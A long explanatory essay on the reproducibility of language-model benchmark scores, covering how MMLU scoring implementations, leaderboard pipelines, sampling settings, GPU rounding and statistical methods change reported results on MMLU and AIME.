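| C | 15% | 4 | 0.60% | −1.28 |
| D | 5% | 5 | 0.03% | −1.62 |

The original code marks the model's answer right because B is the most probable of the four letters. HELM marks it wrong because the model would have written "Zygote". The harness marks it wrong because the full text of answer C is the most probable, though B would score highest with the length correction.

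### What the three implementations gave

Hugging Face ran eight models through all three programs. Guessing would score about 25 percent.

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
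| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Falcon-40B scores 3.9 points higher than LLaMA-65B with the EleutherAI harness, but 7.8 points lower with the original code and 6.6 points lower with HELM. Each gap is more than six standard errors, so a significance test would have supported whichever ranking the evaluator's software produced. The shift is systematic, so a larger exam would only have made evaluators more confident in their conflicting rankings.

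No constant could convert scores from one implementation into scores from another. Compared with the original code, the harness lowers LLaMA-65B's score by 14.8 points and raises Falcon-7B's by 9.6. It also halves the gap between the best and worst models, from 38 points to 19.

The prompts, or some other small difference between the programs, must also have affected the scores. If HELM and the original code had sent identical prompts, HELM could never have given the higher score, because a letter that is more probable than every other token is also more probable than the other three letters. But HELM's score is higher for five of the eight models, including Falcon-7B, where the difference is 2.4 points.

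Hugging Face considered choosing the implementation with the highest average score, to bring out as much of each model's ability as possible. It believed this was the original code, but HELM's average is slightly higher in Hugging Face's own table (42.6 against 42.3). Hugging Face also worried that comparing only four letters helps weak models too much, because they can't give an answer outside the list. It left the choice to the harness's maintainers, who had meanwhile rewritten their MMLU task to match the original code. Hugging Face then reran the leaderboard.

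### Knowing the answer and choosing the letter

In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), the maintainers describe the old method as scoring the text of each answer without its letter, which differs slightly from Hugging Face's description. To isolate its effect, they kept the MMLU prompt the same and changed only the strings whose probabilities they compared. They ran a similar comparison on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but there the answer-text version also left the options out of the prompt. None of the prompts included solved examples. The 95 percent intervals are about ±0.8 points on MMLU and ±2.2 to 2.9 on ARC.

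| Model | MMLU, answer text | MMLU, letter | ARC, answer text | ARC, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 27.6 | 24.5 | 38.0 | 26.6 |
| Falcon-7B | 29.1 | 25.4 | 40.2 | 25.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 39.8 | 41.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 50.1 | 72.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 59.7 | 67.1 | 56.7 | 81.3 |

Stronger models do better when scored on letters, and weaker ones do better when scored on answer text. A letter score depends on both knowing the answer and matching it to a label, and GPT-NeoX-20B can't do the matching. On ARC's easier questions it scores 72.4 percent with answer text and 26.5 percent with letters, and the maintainers found from reading its outputs that it wasn't following the format. EleutherAI had trained this model on its own dataset, the Pile. Biderman and colleagues write that if letters had been the standard at the time, they might well have concluded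 that the dataset was garbage and spent a great deal of work looking for the fault.

They also suspect that the developers of Mistral and LLaMA used the letter format for their published ARC results, because only that format gave scores consistent with the published ones. They found no mention of this in the technical reports. A reader who reran Mistral-7B with answer text could get a score more than 20 points below the published one and have no way of knowing why.

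### The EleutherAI harness

In the EleutherAI harness, a benchmark is a short configuration file. It specifies the dataset, which part of it to test on, a prompt template, the strings to compare, the metric, and a version number. Switching MMLU from comparing answer letters to comparing answer text means editing one line. The harness turns each test item into one of three kinds of request to the model: the probability of a given continuation, the probability of a whole document, or newly generated text. For generated text, the file can also specify filters that extract the final answer.

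A researcher can report a configuration by naming the task and the software version, or by sharing the edited file. The harness can save every output and item-level score, so that others can recompute the result or run a paired comparison without running the model again. It also prints a standard error by default, but this accounts only for the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

Someone still has to choose the default settings. Biderman and colleagues follow an order of priority:

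1. the procedure that most developers of large models use, if they agree on one
2. a clear official implementation from the benchmark's creators
3. the procedure that most evaluators use
4. the maintainers' own preference among the common implementations

They put developers first mainly for practical reasons. Developers are harder to persuade than evaluators, and many don't let outsiders run their models, so the only way to get comparable numbers is to copy their procedure. The drawback is that the companies being graded have the most say in how the grading works. Copying the developers' common practice is still better than letting each choose separately, because every model at least gets the same treatment.

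MMLU scores also depend on how the results are averaged. The official script averages over all questions, so subjects with more questions count for more. Averaging the 57 subject scores instead can change the result by several points, and papers often don't specify which average they report.

To be reproducible, a score needs to be reported with the harness's version as well as its name. Hugging Face froze the leaderboard's copy so that every model would go through the same code. Meanwhile EleutherAI kept improving the harness, and people who ran the newer version got scores that didn't match the leaderboard's. For the leaderboard's second edition in 2024, the two groups updated the code together, wrote dedicated configuration files and began work on automatic tests to catch changes in the results.

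Developers can also tune their models to a fixed public configuration. Biderman and colleagues report that some fine-tuned models to match the leaderboard's format, down to the separator tokens that a particular version of the harness used.

### HELM

The EleutherAI harness runs whatever benchmarks its users pick, but the Stanford group behind HELM chose the benchmarks itself because developers' choices overlapped so little. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) found that earlier work had tested the average model on only 17.9 percent of HELM's 16 core scenarios, each a task in a particular domain and language. The original papers on two major models, Google's T5 and one of Anthropic's, had no dataset in common.

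"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" ran 30 models on 42 scenarios, bringing coverage of the core scenarios to 96 percent. Every model received the same simple prompts with five solved examples. The paper measured six things besides accuracy, including how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy and how much typing errors affected its results. It published every prompt and completion, so a reader can check whether a model got a question wrong or answered in an unexpected form.

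Liang and colleagues acknowledge that identical prompts, like SentEval's identical classifiers, may suit some models better than others. They found that changing the details of a prompt could raise one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30 to 80 percent.

### Rerunning 25 models in 2024

By 2024 nearly every developer reported an MMLU score, but few used a public harness. When Google compared its Gemini Ultra model with OpenAI's GPT-4, it used a more elaborate procedure for Gemini, in which the model reasons before answering. Gemini scored 90.0 percent that way and 83.7 percent with the usual five examples, below the 86.4 percent OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 with five examples.

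In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang reran 25 models on all 57 subjects with the same five examples per subject. They had each model write out the letter of its answer, because many companies no longer gave outsiders access to token probabilities. The table shows 11 of the models.

| Model | Developer's score | HELM's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.8 | 84.6 | −2.2 |
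| GPT-4 | 86.4 | 82.4 | −4.0 |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn | 81.2 | 78.6 | −2.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.5 | 79.3 | −0.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 79.0 | 75.9 | −3.1 |
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5 | 73.5 | −5.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 77.6 | 77.8 | +0.2 |
| Claude Instant | 73.4 | 68.8 | −4.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 64.3 | 66.1 | +1.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 56.6 | −3.5 |
| Phi-2 | 56.7 | 58.4 | +1.7 |

These differences are much smaller than those of 2023, but they still change how the models rank. Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Sonnet score higher than Mixtral 8x22B in the developers' figures and lower in HELM's.

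The differences also vary with how a model is made available. All eight models that outsiders could use only through a company's service scored lower on HELM, by 3.1 points on average. The 17 models with downloadable weights scored 0.5 points higher on average, and only Mistral 7B lost more than 0.2 points. Developers of closed models may have chosen more flattering settings, or HELM's bare prompts may work better for models that simply continue a text than for models trained to chat. Another possible reason for GPT-4 and PaLM 2 is that their developers tested internal versions they never released. The scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

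Mai and Liang could not give the Claude models the same prompts as the other models. Anthropic's interface rejected any Claude 2 prompt that wasn't laid out as a dialogue between a human and an assistant, so they rewrote the prompts. Claude 3 accepted the standard prompt but replied in full sentences, which HELM would have marked wrong even when the answer was correct, so they added an instruction to answer with a single letter. The other models didn't get this help, although it is hard to see it as an unfair advantage.

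### Smaller versions of large exams

HELM's first round took 4,939 runs, which cost $38,001 in fees to model providers and used about 19,500 GPU hours. The Stanford group therefore made HELM Lite, a smaller version with ten scenarios. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), which trains models to cheat on public tests, uses HELM Lite because the full suite is harder to run.

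HELM Lite includes only five of MMLU's 57 subjects: abstract algebra, college chemistry, computer security, econometrics and US foreign policy. Mai and Liang warn that its MMLU scores often differ from those on the full exam. Cutting whole subjects increases the score's sampling error and also changes what it measures, since a model gets no credit for being good at law or medicine.

Other researchers try to choose better questions by using the answers of models that have already taken the full exam. Anchor Points, for example, groups questions on which earlier models behaved alike and keeps one from each group. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, compared four such methods with random selection. For MMLU, they took the results of 366 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and randomly split the models into two groups, one for choosing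 the questions and one for testing the choice. They repeated this 50 times.

One study measured, for each small test, the smallest accuracy gap on the full benchmark at which the test ranks two models correctly at least 80 percent of the time. With ten MMLU questions, the gap was 20 points when the questions were chosen randomly and 12.5 points when they were chosen by the tinyBenchmarks method. No method got below 3 points with ten questions. With about 250 questions or more, random selection did about as well as the other methods, with gaps of 2 points or less.

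This standard is more lenient than the minimum detectable effect because the better model only has to score higher, not by a statistically significant margin. With randomly chosen questions, that requires a gap of about 0.84 standard errors instead of 2.8, so a test that can rank models 2 points apart would need a gap of 6 or 7 points to show a significant difference.

Anchor Points was the best method at ten questions and the worst at 1,000. When it divided MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, into 1,000 groups, nearly half the groups contained a single question, while the largest tenth contained half of all the questions. Each group contributed one question, so a question that resembled hundreds of others counted no more than one that resembled none.

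People usually compare models of similar size, which tend to have similar scores. Among 32 chat-style models with 8 billion parameters, 51 percent of pairs were within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro. No method could reliably order those pairs with 25 questions. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods couldn't reliably order the 21 percent of pairs that were within 2 points. Small tests are fine for rough sorting, and Yauney and colleagues recommend them for that.

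All of these figures are calculated as if the full benchmark's ranking were correct. If the full exam had ranked Falcon-40B above LLaMA-65B because of how the harness determined the models' answers, a small version that matched the full ranking perfectly would have repeated the mistake.

### When more questions stop helping

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, asked which benchmarks are useful while a model is still in development. Developers often train small models on several candidate datasets, then train a large model on the dataset that does best. A benchmark is useful for this if it ranks the datasets the same way at both sizes. The researchers used models of 60 to 750 million parameters to predict how 25 training datasets would rank at about 1 billion. They defined decision accuracy as the share of dataset pairs ranked in the same order at both sizes.

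A benchmark's signal here is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over the last few saved copies from its training run, also divided by the average. Those copies are almost the same model, so differences between their scores mostly don't reflect differences in quality. The questions and settings stay fixed, so this noise is separate from sampling error and the effect of the configuration. The ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while signal or noise alone correlated only weakly with it.

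They then ranked MMLU's subjects by this ratio and kept the top 16. Together, these had a higher ratio than all 57 subjects, and their decision accuracy was 2.6 points higher. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so this small gain corresponds to about eight more pairs in the right order.

Heineman and colleagues suggest that some subjects do harm because they contain more mistakes. Of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5 percent of questions, ten were also among the 20 with the lowest ratio. About seven would be expected by chance, so the overlap is only weak support for this explanation.

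Random samples from other benchmarks showed the same limit. All the benchmarks improved as the samples grew to about 1,000 questions, and some gained little after that. A sample of 1,000 questions from ARC-Easy gave better decisions than all of MMLU. A set of more than 30,000 questions written by a language model was noisier than 300 questions from ARC-Easy.

Changing the metric helped more than changing the number of questions. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the text of the correct answer, adjusted for its length, instead of counting right answers. MMLU's signal-to-noise ratio rose from 9.8 to 35.9, and its decision accuracy with 150-million-parameter models rose from 89 to 92 percent. Models this small score at chance when they have to choose a letter, much as Falcon-7B did in 2023, but they still assign somewhat higher probabilities to right answers than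 to wrong ones.

Someone comparing two finished models that are a point apart on MMLU still needs thousands of questions. The extra questions won't help developers choosing training data if their small models learn nothing that the questions can measure.

### What became of the leaderboard

In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all the leaderboard's benchmarks. Models had reached human-level scores on MMLU, some had probably trained on test questions, and researchers had found errors in the answer key. MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question instead of four, replaced MMLU. The old leaderboard had also mis-scored GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because its software cut off answers at the first colon, which penalized wordy models. Some models that had scored zero on GSM8K did well on the new mathematics test.

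*Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions on that test in February 2025 because the software had rejected correct answers in an unexpected format. The average score on the test rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. As with SentEval's padding error, the same fault had affected everyone who used the shared pipeline. But because all the submissions had gone through one pipeline, Hugging Face could correct them all at once.

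A month later, burtenshaw announced in a post on Hugging Face's site that the leaderboard was retired and recommended more specialized ones run by other groups. It had evaluated over 11,000 models, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals*. Some users objected that independent developers had lost the only place where they could have their models tested alongside those of large companies.

The best models scored above 91 percent on MMLU by the time Hugging Face published *Community Evals* (2026). The company now lets each benchmark host its own leaderboard and stores scores with the models. Anyone can submit a score, and a badge marks results that others can reproduce. InfoQ (2026) describes the aim as making evaluation reports more consistent and easier to trace. The old leaderboard's main advantage was that one group ran every model the same way. Scores on a new leaderboard may come from different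 people using different settings, so readers have to check the specification behind each score before comparing them.

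## Mathematics contests with 30 problems: re-running reasoning models on AIME

Reasoning models write out long working before they give an answer. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download. Researchers needed harder tests for these models than MMLU, and many chose the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students and a qualifier for the USA's mathematical olympiad. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it and a guess almost never succeeds. New problems appear each year, and a model whose training data predates them can't have memorized the answers.

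AIME has two exams a year with 15 problems each, so the AIME 2024 benchmark has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points. Researchers often add AMC 2023, which comes from an easier contest in the same series and circulates in versions of 40 and 83 problems.

### Temperature, top-p and Pass@1

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score z. The software converts these scores to probabilities proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and at 0 the software always picks the top one, which is called greedy decoding. Top-p limits the choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p, so a top-p of 0.95 excludes the least likely tokens, which together hold about 5 percent of the probability.

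Above temperature 0, a model may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the problems. Researchers estimate it by running the exam several times with different random seeds and averaging the scores.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, collected the AIME 2024 settings behind 21 published models. Six of them show how little the developers agreed on:

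| Model | Temperature | Top-p | Length limit (tokens) | Runs averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 64 |
| DeepScaleR | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 16 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 0.7 | 0.8 | 32,768 | 5 |
| LIMR | 0.4 | 0.95 | 3,072 | 4 |
| LIMO | 0 | 1 | 32,768 | 1 |
| Oat-Zero | 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 1 |

The developers also used seven different software packages, not counting code they wrote themselves.

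### Changing one setting at a time

To measure run-to-run variance, Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, under 20 random seeds each. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. If the attempts are independent, 15 points can't be a standard deviation. A right-or-wrong item has a variance of at most ¼, so a 30-item score can't have a standard deviation above √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. In their own later results for AIME 2024, the standard deviation never exceeds 8.9 points. The 15 points are more likely the difference between the best and worst seeds, which is still a large gap.

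They then varied the settings, normally averaging ten seeds for each AIME score.

| What they varied | Largest shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 | 15 |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | 8 |
| Computing cluster, five in all | 8 |
| Evaluation software, two packages | 4.5 |

Some of this is seed noise that remains after averaging. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 or 6 points, a ten-run average still has a standard error of 1.6 to 1.9. The best and worst of eleven equally good temperatures would differ by 5 or 6 points by chance, and the best and worst of five identical clusters by about 4. The temperature effect is clearly larger. The figures for top-p and clusters are less convincing, because each is the largest shift among several models. Accuracy did tend to rise with top-p across the datasets, which chance would not produce. Higher temperatures also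 tended to raise accuracy, but with more variation between seeds.

The text of the paper describes differences of 1 to 2 points between evaluation packages, but its table includes a larger one. S1.1-7B scored 22.2 in LightEval and 17.7 in Evalchemy, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6 in both. Each score averages only three runs, or 90 answers, so S1.1-7B's gap is 20 correct answers against 16. The researchers later measured a standard deviation of 3.2 points across seeds for this model, which makes the 4.5-point gap about 1.7 standard errors. Three runs are too few to show that the software caused it.

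The limit on output length and the prompt format also shifted scores systematically. A low limit cuts off long solutions before the model reaches an answer, and the software marks them wrong. Models trained to follow instructions did best with a mathematics prompt in the chat layout they had learned, and worse with the bare question. Some base models without this training may do better without any prompt.

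### Why the hardware matters

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, found that rounding causes a model's answers to mathematics problems to vary between clusters. Most evaluators run models in BF16, a 16-bit number format precise to two or three decimal digits. The next number after 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. Suppose a program adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also rounds to 1.

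The order of additions on a graphics processor (GPU) depends on the type of chip, the number of chips and how many problems the software handles at once. The resulting differences in rounding usually change nothing. But in one of the researchers' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent on one setup, while on another it gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. Greedy decoding therefore picks "know" on the first setup and "have" on the second, and the two solutions diverge from there. A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens, so it has many chances to reach such a near-tie.

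Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across those combinations, in percentage points. FP16 is a more precise 16-bit format than BF16, and FP32 uses 32 bits.

| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 |
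| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 |

The first two are reasoning models. Their scores varied about as much with the hardware as they normally do with the random seed, even though greedy decoding uses no randomness. On MATH500, a set of 500 contest-style problems, the variation was far smaller.

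They recommend either averaging several runs at a nonzero temperature or, for a single greedy run, computing in FP32. Their software, LayerCast, saves memory by storing the model in 16 bits and converting to 32 for the calculations. Computing in FP32 makes a greedy score repeatable, which helps anyone checking a published number. It doesn't make the score a better estimate of the model's ability, because a near-tie between two words can still decide whether the model gets a problem right.

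### Fifty runs of one exam

Microsoft's report on its own reasoning model, *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), includes results from running several models 50 times each on AIME 2025. Single runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored between 30 and 70 percent, and those of OpenAI's o3-mini scored between 70 and 100 percent. The report presents these ranges with smoothed curves, which may exaggerate them a little. The DeepSeek model's scores had a standard deviation of 5.8 points, so 50 runs would normally span about 26 points, not 40. Even so, two groups could have reported 45 and 60 percent for the same model without either making a mistake.

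Abdin and colleagues warn that even two five-run averages of the same model can differ by 5 to 10 points. With a standard deviation of 5.8 points between single runs, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 3.7 points, which supports the lower half of that range.

The Microsoft team also chose which saved copy of Phi-4-reasoning-plus to release by its AIME 2024 score. Its published score of 81.3 on that exam therefore has the same upward bias as the best of several BERT runs, but its 78.0 on AIME 2025 does not.

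*Evaluation is All You Need* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists the scores from individual runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B on AIME 2024 with identical settings. They range from 20.0 to 43.3. The first ten runs average 28.3 and the next ten average 35.0, a difference of two problems, even though ten runs is the minimum that Hochlehnert and colleagues propose.

To decide how many runs are enough, Zhu and colleagues use

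N ≥ (z · s / ε)²

where s is the standard deviation between runs, ε the acceptable error, and z is 1.645 for 90 percent confidence. For an error of 1 point, they needed 93 runs of the 1.5B model on AIME 2024, which implies a deviation of about 5.9 points. On GPQA-Diamond, with its 198 questions, 26 runs were enough. The runs must use different seeds. When they repeated the 1.5B model with one fixed seed, its average stopped changing after one or two repeats because it kept producing the same answers.

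With 64 runs per setting, they could also see systematic shifts that seed noise would have hidden:

- Some AIME problems come with diagrams. Public copies of the exam differ in whether they include the drawing code, and this changed scores by up to 3.9 points.
- Putting the instruction before the problem instead of after it made less than 2 points' difference, as did splitting the model over two GPUs.
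- On GPQA-Diamond, some packages always list the correct answer first. Moving it elsewhere mostly changed scores by more than 5 points.

The 1.5B model scored 40.3 on GPQA when the correct answer was always in position A. DeepSeek had published a score of 33.8, so the difference is easy to mistake for progress.

### A common pipeline and the claims of 2025

Many groups in early 2025 started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had trained on worked solutions from the full R1. They trained it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, and reported gains on AIME. Hochlehnert and colleagues put these models through one pipeline:

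1. All evaluations run in the same software container, with LightEval, on one type of GPU that anyone can rent.
2. AIME and AMC scores average ten seeds, and scores on larger benchmarks average three.
3. The evaluator tunes temperature and top-p for each model, then keeps them fixed across benchmarks.
4. Each model gets its own chat layout and as much output length as it can handle.
5. The marking program checks whether two expressions are mathematically equal, not whether they match character by character.
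6. The evaluator publishes the code, prompts and outputs.

Tuning the temperature separately for each model is fairer than using one temperature for all of them, but choosing it on the test problems inflates the scores. If eleven temperatures were equally good and each was averaged over ten seeds, the best-scoring one would look 2.5 to 3 points better than it is. Comparisons between models are distorted less than the scores themselves, as long as the evaluator tries the same number of temperatures for each model.

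The table shows some of the results, with the standard deviation over seeds after each mean.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, the starting point | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 | 71.5 ± 3.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 | 75.0 ± 3.3 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 84.2 ± 1.1 | 69.2 ± 5.5 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 | 86.6 ± 0.6 | 79.5 ± 5.1 |
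| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 | 72.5 ± 5.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 | 78.8 ± 4.1 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 | 76.2 ± 4.6 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but these almost entirely disappeared when the models were re-run. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that most of the reinforcement-learning variants brought no meaningful improvement and that only DeepScaleR improved robustly.

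The first half of that claim is well supported for the Open-RS models, but the evidence for singling out DeepScaleR is weaker. Across the study's six benchmarks, DeepScaleR averages 53.0 and FastCuRL 52.9, and FastCuRL scores higher on three. They differ mainly on AIME 2025, where DeepScaleR leads by 3.3 points, or one problem out of 30.

A harder exam explains most of the drop in scores on AIME 2025, which the researchers also read as a sign that reinforcement learning had overfitted to the older exam. The starting model lost 6.4 points between the two exams, almost as much as DeepScaleR, which lost 6.7. Abdin and colleagues tested models on AIME exams going back to 1983 and found that most did substantially worse on the 2025 problems than on those of other years. FastCuRL lost 9.3 points, so it may have overfitted a little.

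These findings cover small models from early 2025 and don't show that reinforcement learning fails in general. In the same study, reinforcement learning clearly improved base models that hadn't learned from R1's solutions. For example, Oat-Zero-7B scored 79.4 on MATH500, compared with 64.3 for the model it started from. Ordinary training on worked solutions did even better on several benchmarks.

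### What ten runs leave uncertain

STILL-3 scored 6.0 points above its starting model on AIME 2024. The standard error of that difference is 2.3 points if calculated from the seed deviations alone, so the gain looks significant. But STILL-3 gained only 1.7 points on AIME 2025, and Hochlehnert and colleagues don't consider it an improvement. Averaging over seeds measures how well a model does on these 30 problems, but not how well it would do on 30 others.

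Miller separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Let xᵢ be the model's chance of solving problem i, and let σᵢ² be the variance of a single attempt at it. With n problems and K runs of each, the variance of the average score is

(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

where E[σ²] is the average of the σᵢ². The first term comes from the choice of problems and the second from the runs. Only the second shrinks as K grows.

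For a test marked right or wrong, the two parts can be worked out from a mean score and a seed deviation. For R1-Distill-1.5B these are 28.7 and 4.8:

1. The total variance of a single run is p(1 − p)/n = 0.287 × 0.713 / 30 = 0.00682. Its square root is 8.3 points.
2. The seeds account for 4.8² = 23.0 of the total 68.2, in squared points.
3. The remaining 45.2 comes from the choice of problems. Its square root is 6.7 points.

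| Runs | Run part | Item part | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| 64 | 0.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Averaging ten runs cuts the part of the standard error that comes from variation between runs by two thirds, but it cuts the total by only a sixth. The 95 percent interval still extends from 15 to 42 percent, about 13.5 points on each side. Using the same computing time on new problems would reduce the error far more. Four runs of 30 problems give a standard error of 7.1 points, while one run of 120 similar problems gives 4.1.

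The split is approximate because ten seeds give only a rough estimate of the deviation. The 5.9-point deviation implied by Zhu and colleagues' 93 runs would put the item part at about 5.9 points as well. The calculation also treats the problems as a random draw from a large pool. But AIME's organizers arrange each exam from easy to hard, so two exams resemble each other more than two random draws would, though some years are clearly harder than others.

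Pooling all 300 answers from ten runs and applying the simple formula would give a standard error of 2.6 points instead of 6.9. The smaller figure is wrong because the formula treats ten attempts at one problem as ten independent problems. Miller advises averaging the attempts at each problem first and computing the standard error from those 30 averages.

Lowering the temperature doesn't make scores more reliable, even though it makes repeated runs agree. Miller shows why with a simple example. Suppose a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance from the choice of questions is 1/12 per question, and the variance from sampling is 1/6. At temperature 0, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. The sampling variance disappears, but the variance from the choice of questions rises to 1/4, which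 equals the old total, and averaging over repeated runs can no longer reduce it.

Sometimes only the variation between runs matters, because the questions on the test are the only ones of interest. Wang gives two examples, a driving test with a published list of questions and a set of important open problems. AIME is different, because nobody needs the answers to these particular 30 problems.

### How far pairing helps

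The item part shrinks when two models take the same exam, because both find the same problems hard. Suppose both have the figures of R1-Distill-1.5B, and let ρ be the correlation between their chances of solving each problem. The standard error of the difference, in points, is then

√(2 × [6.7² × (1 − ρ) + 4.8²/K])

| | 1 run each | 10 runs each | 64 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different exams | 11.7 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
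| Same exam, ρ = 0.5 | 9.6 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Same exam, ρ = 0.9 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Same exam, ρ = 0.97 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

Neither pairing nor averaging helps much alone. If the models are similar, pairing removes most of the noise from the choice of questions. The noise from sampling answers is then the larger part, and averaging over runs removes it. Wang found the same pattern in real data. In paired comparisons between typical models, sampling answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval's 164 programming exercises, a difference must be about 11 points to be significant with neither remedy, 8 points with one and 2 to 4 points with both.

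In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to follow its own majority answers. After training on AMC problems, its accuracy on AIME 2024, measured with 32 attempts per problem, rose from 32.5 to 39.5 percent. A paired bootstrap over the 30 problems gave a 95 percent interval of 3.3 to 11.0 points for the gain. This implies a standard error of about 2 points, compared with roughly 10 for an unpaired comparison, and a correlation above 0.95 between the per-problem scores before and after training. Training on the AIME problems themselves, without the answers, produced a gain of 12.1 points, with an interval nearly twice as wide (5.3 to 19.8). Pairing helps less after heavier training because such training changes which problems a model can solve.

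On AIME 2025, the AMC-trained model gained only 2.5 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 6.8. Because that interval includes zero, this exam alone would not have shown whether the model had improved. Gkountouras and colleagues combined the two exams into 60 problems and found a gain of 4.7 points, with an interval from 2.0 to 7.7.

By the same kind of calculation, DeepScaleR's 8.3-point gain on AIME 2024 is significant only if the correlation between its per-problem results and the starting model's is above about 0.87. A correlation that high is plausible because DeepScaleR was trained from that model, and the similar gain on AIME 2025 makes it more plausible. Checking it would require results for each problem, which the published means and standard deviations don't include.

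### Error bars for 30 problems

Miller's error bars rest on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues object that benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items are too small for this method. In one of their examples, a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, some of the standard intervals extend past 100 percent. In their simulations, both the standard formula and the bootstrap gave intervals that were too narrow, so the intervals from the 30-problem bootstrap above are probably slightly narrow as well.

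Their Bayesian alternative starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After S right answers out of N, the probabilities follow a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution, and the middle 95 percent of it is the interval. These are the intervals for one run of AIME:

| Right answers | Standard formula | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 30 | 13.6 to 46.4 | 16.7 to 47.9 | 16.7 to 48.0 |
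| 27 of 30 | 79.3 to 100.7 | 74.4 to 96.5 | 74.2 to 96.4 |
| 30 of 30 | 100 to 100 | 88.6 to 100 | 88.8 to 99.9 |

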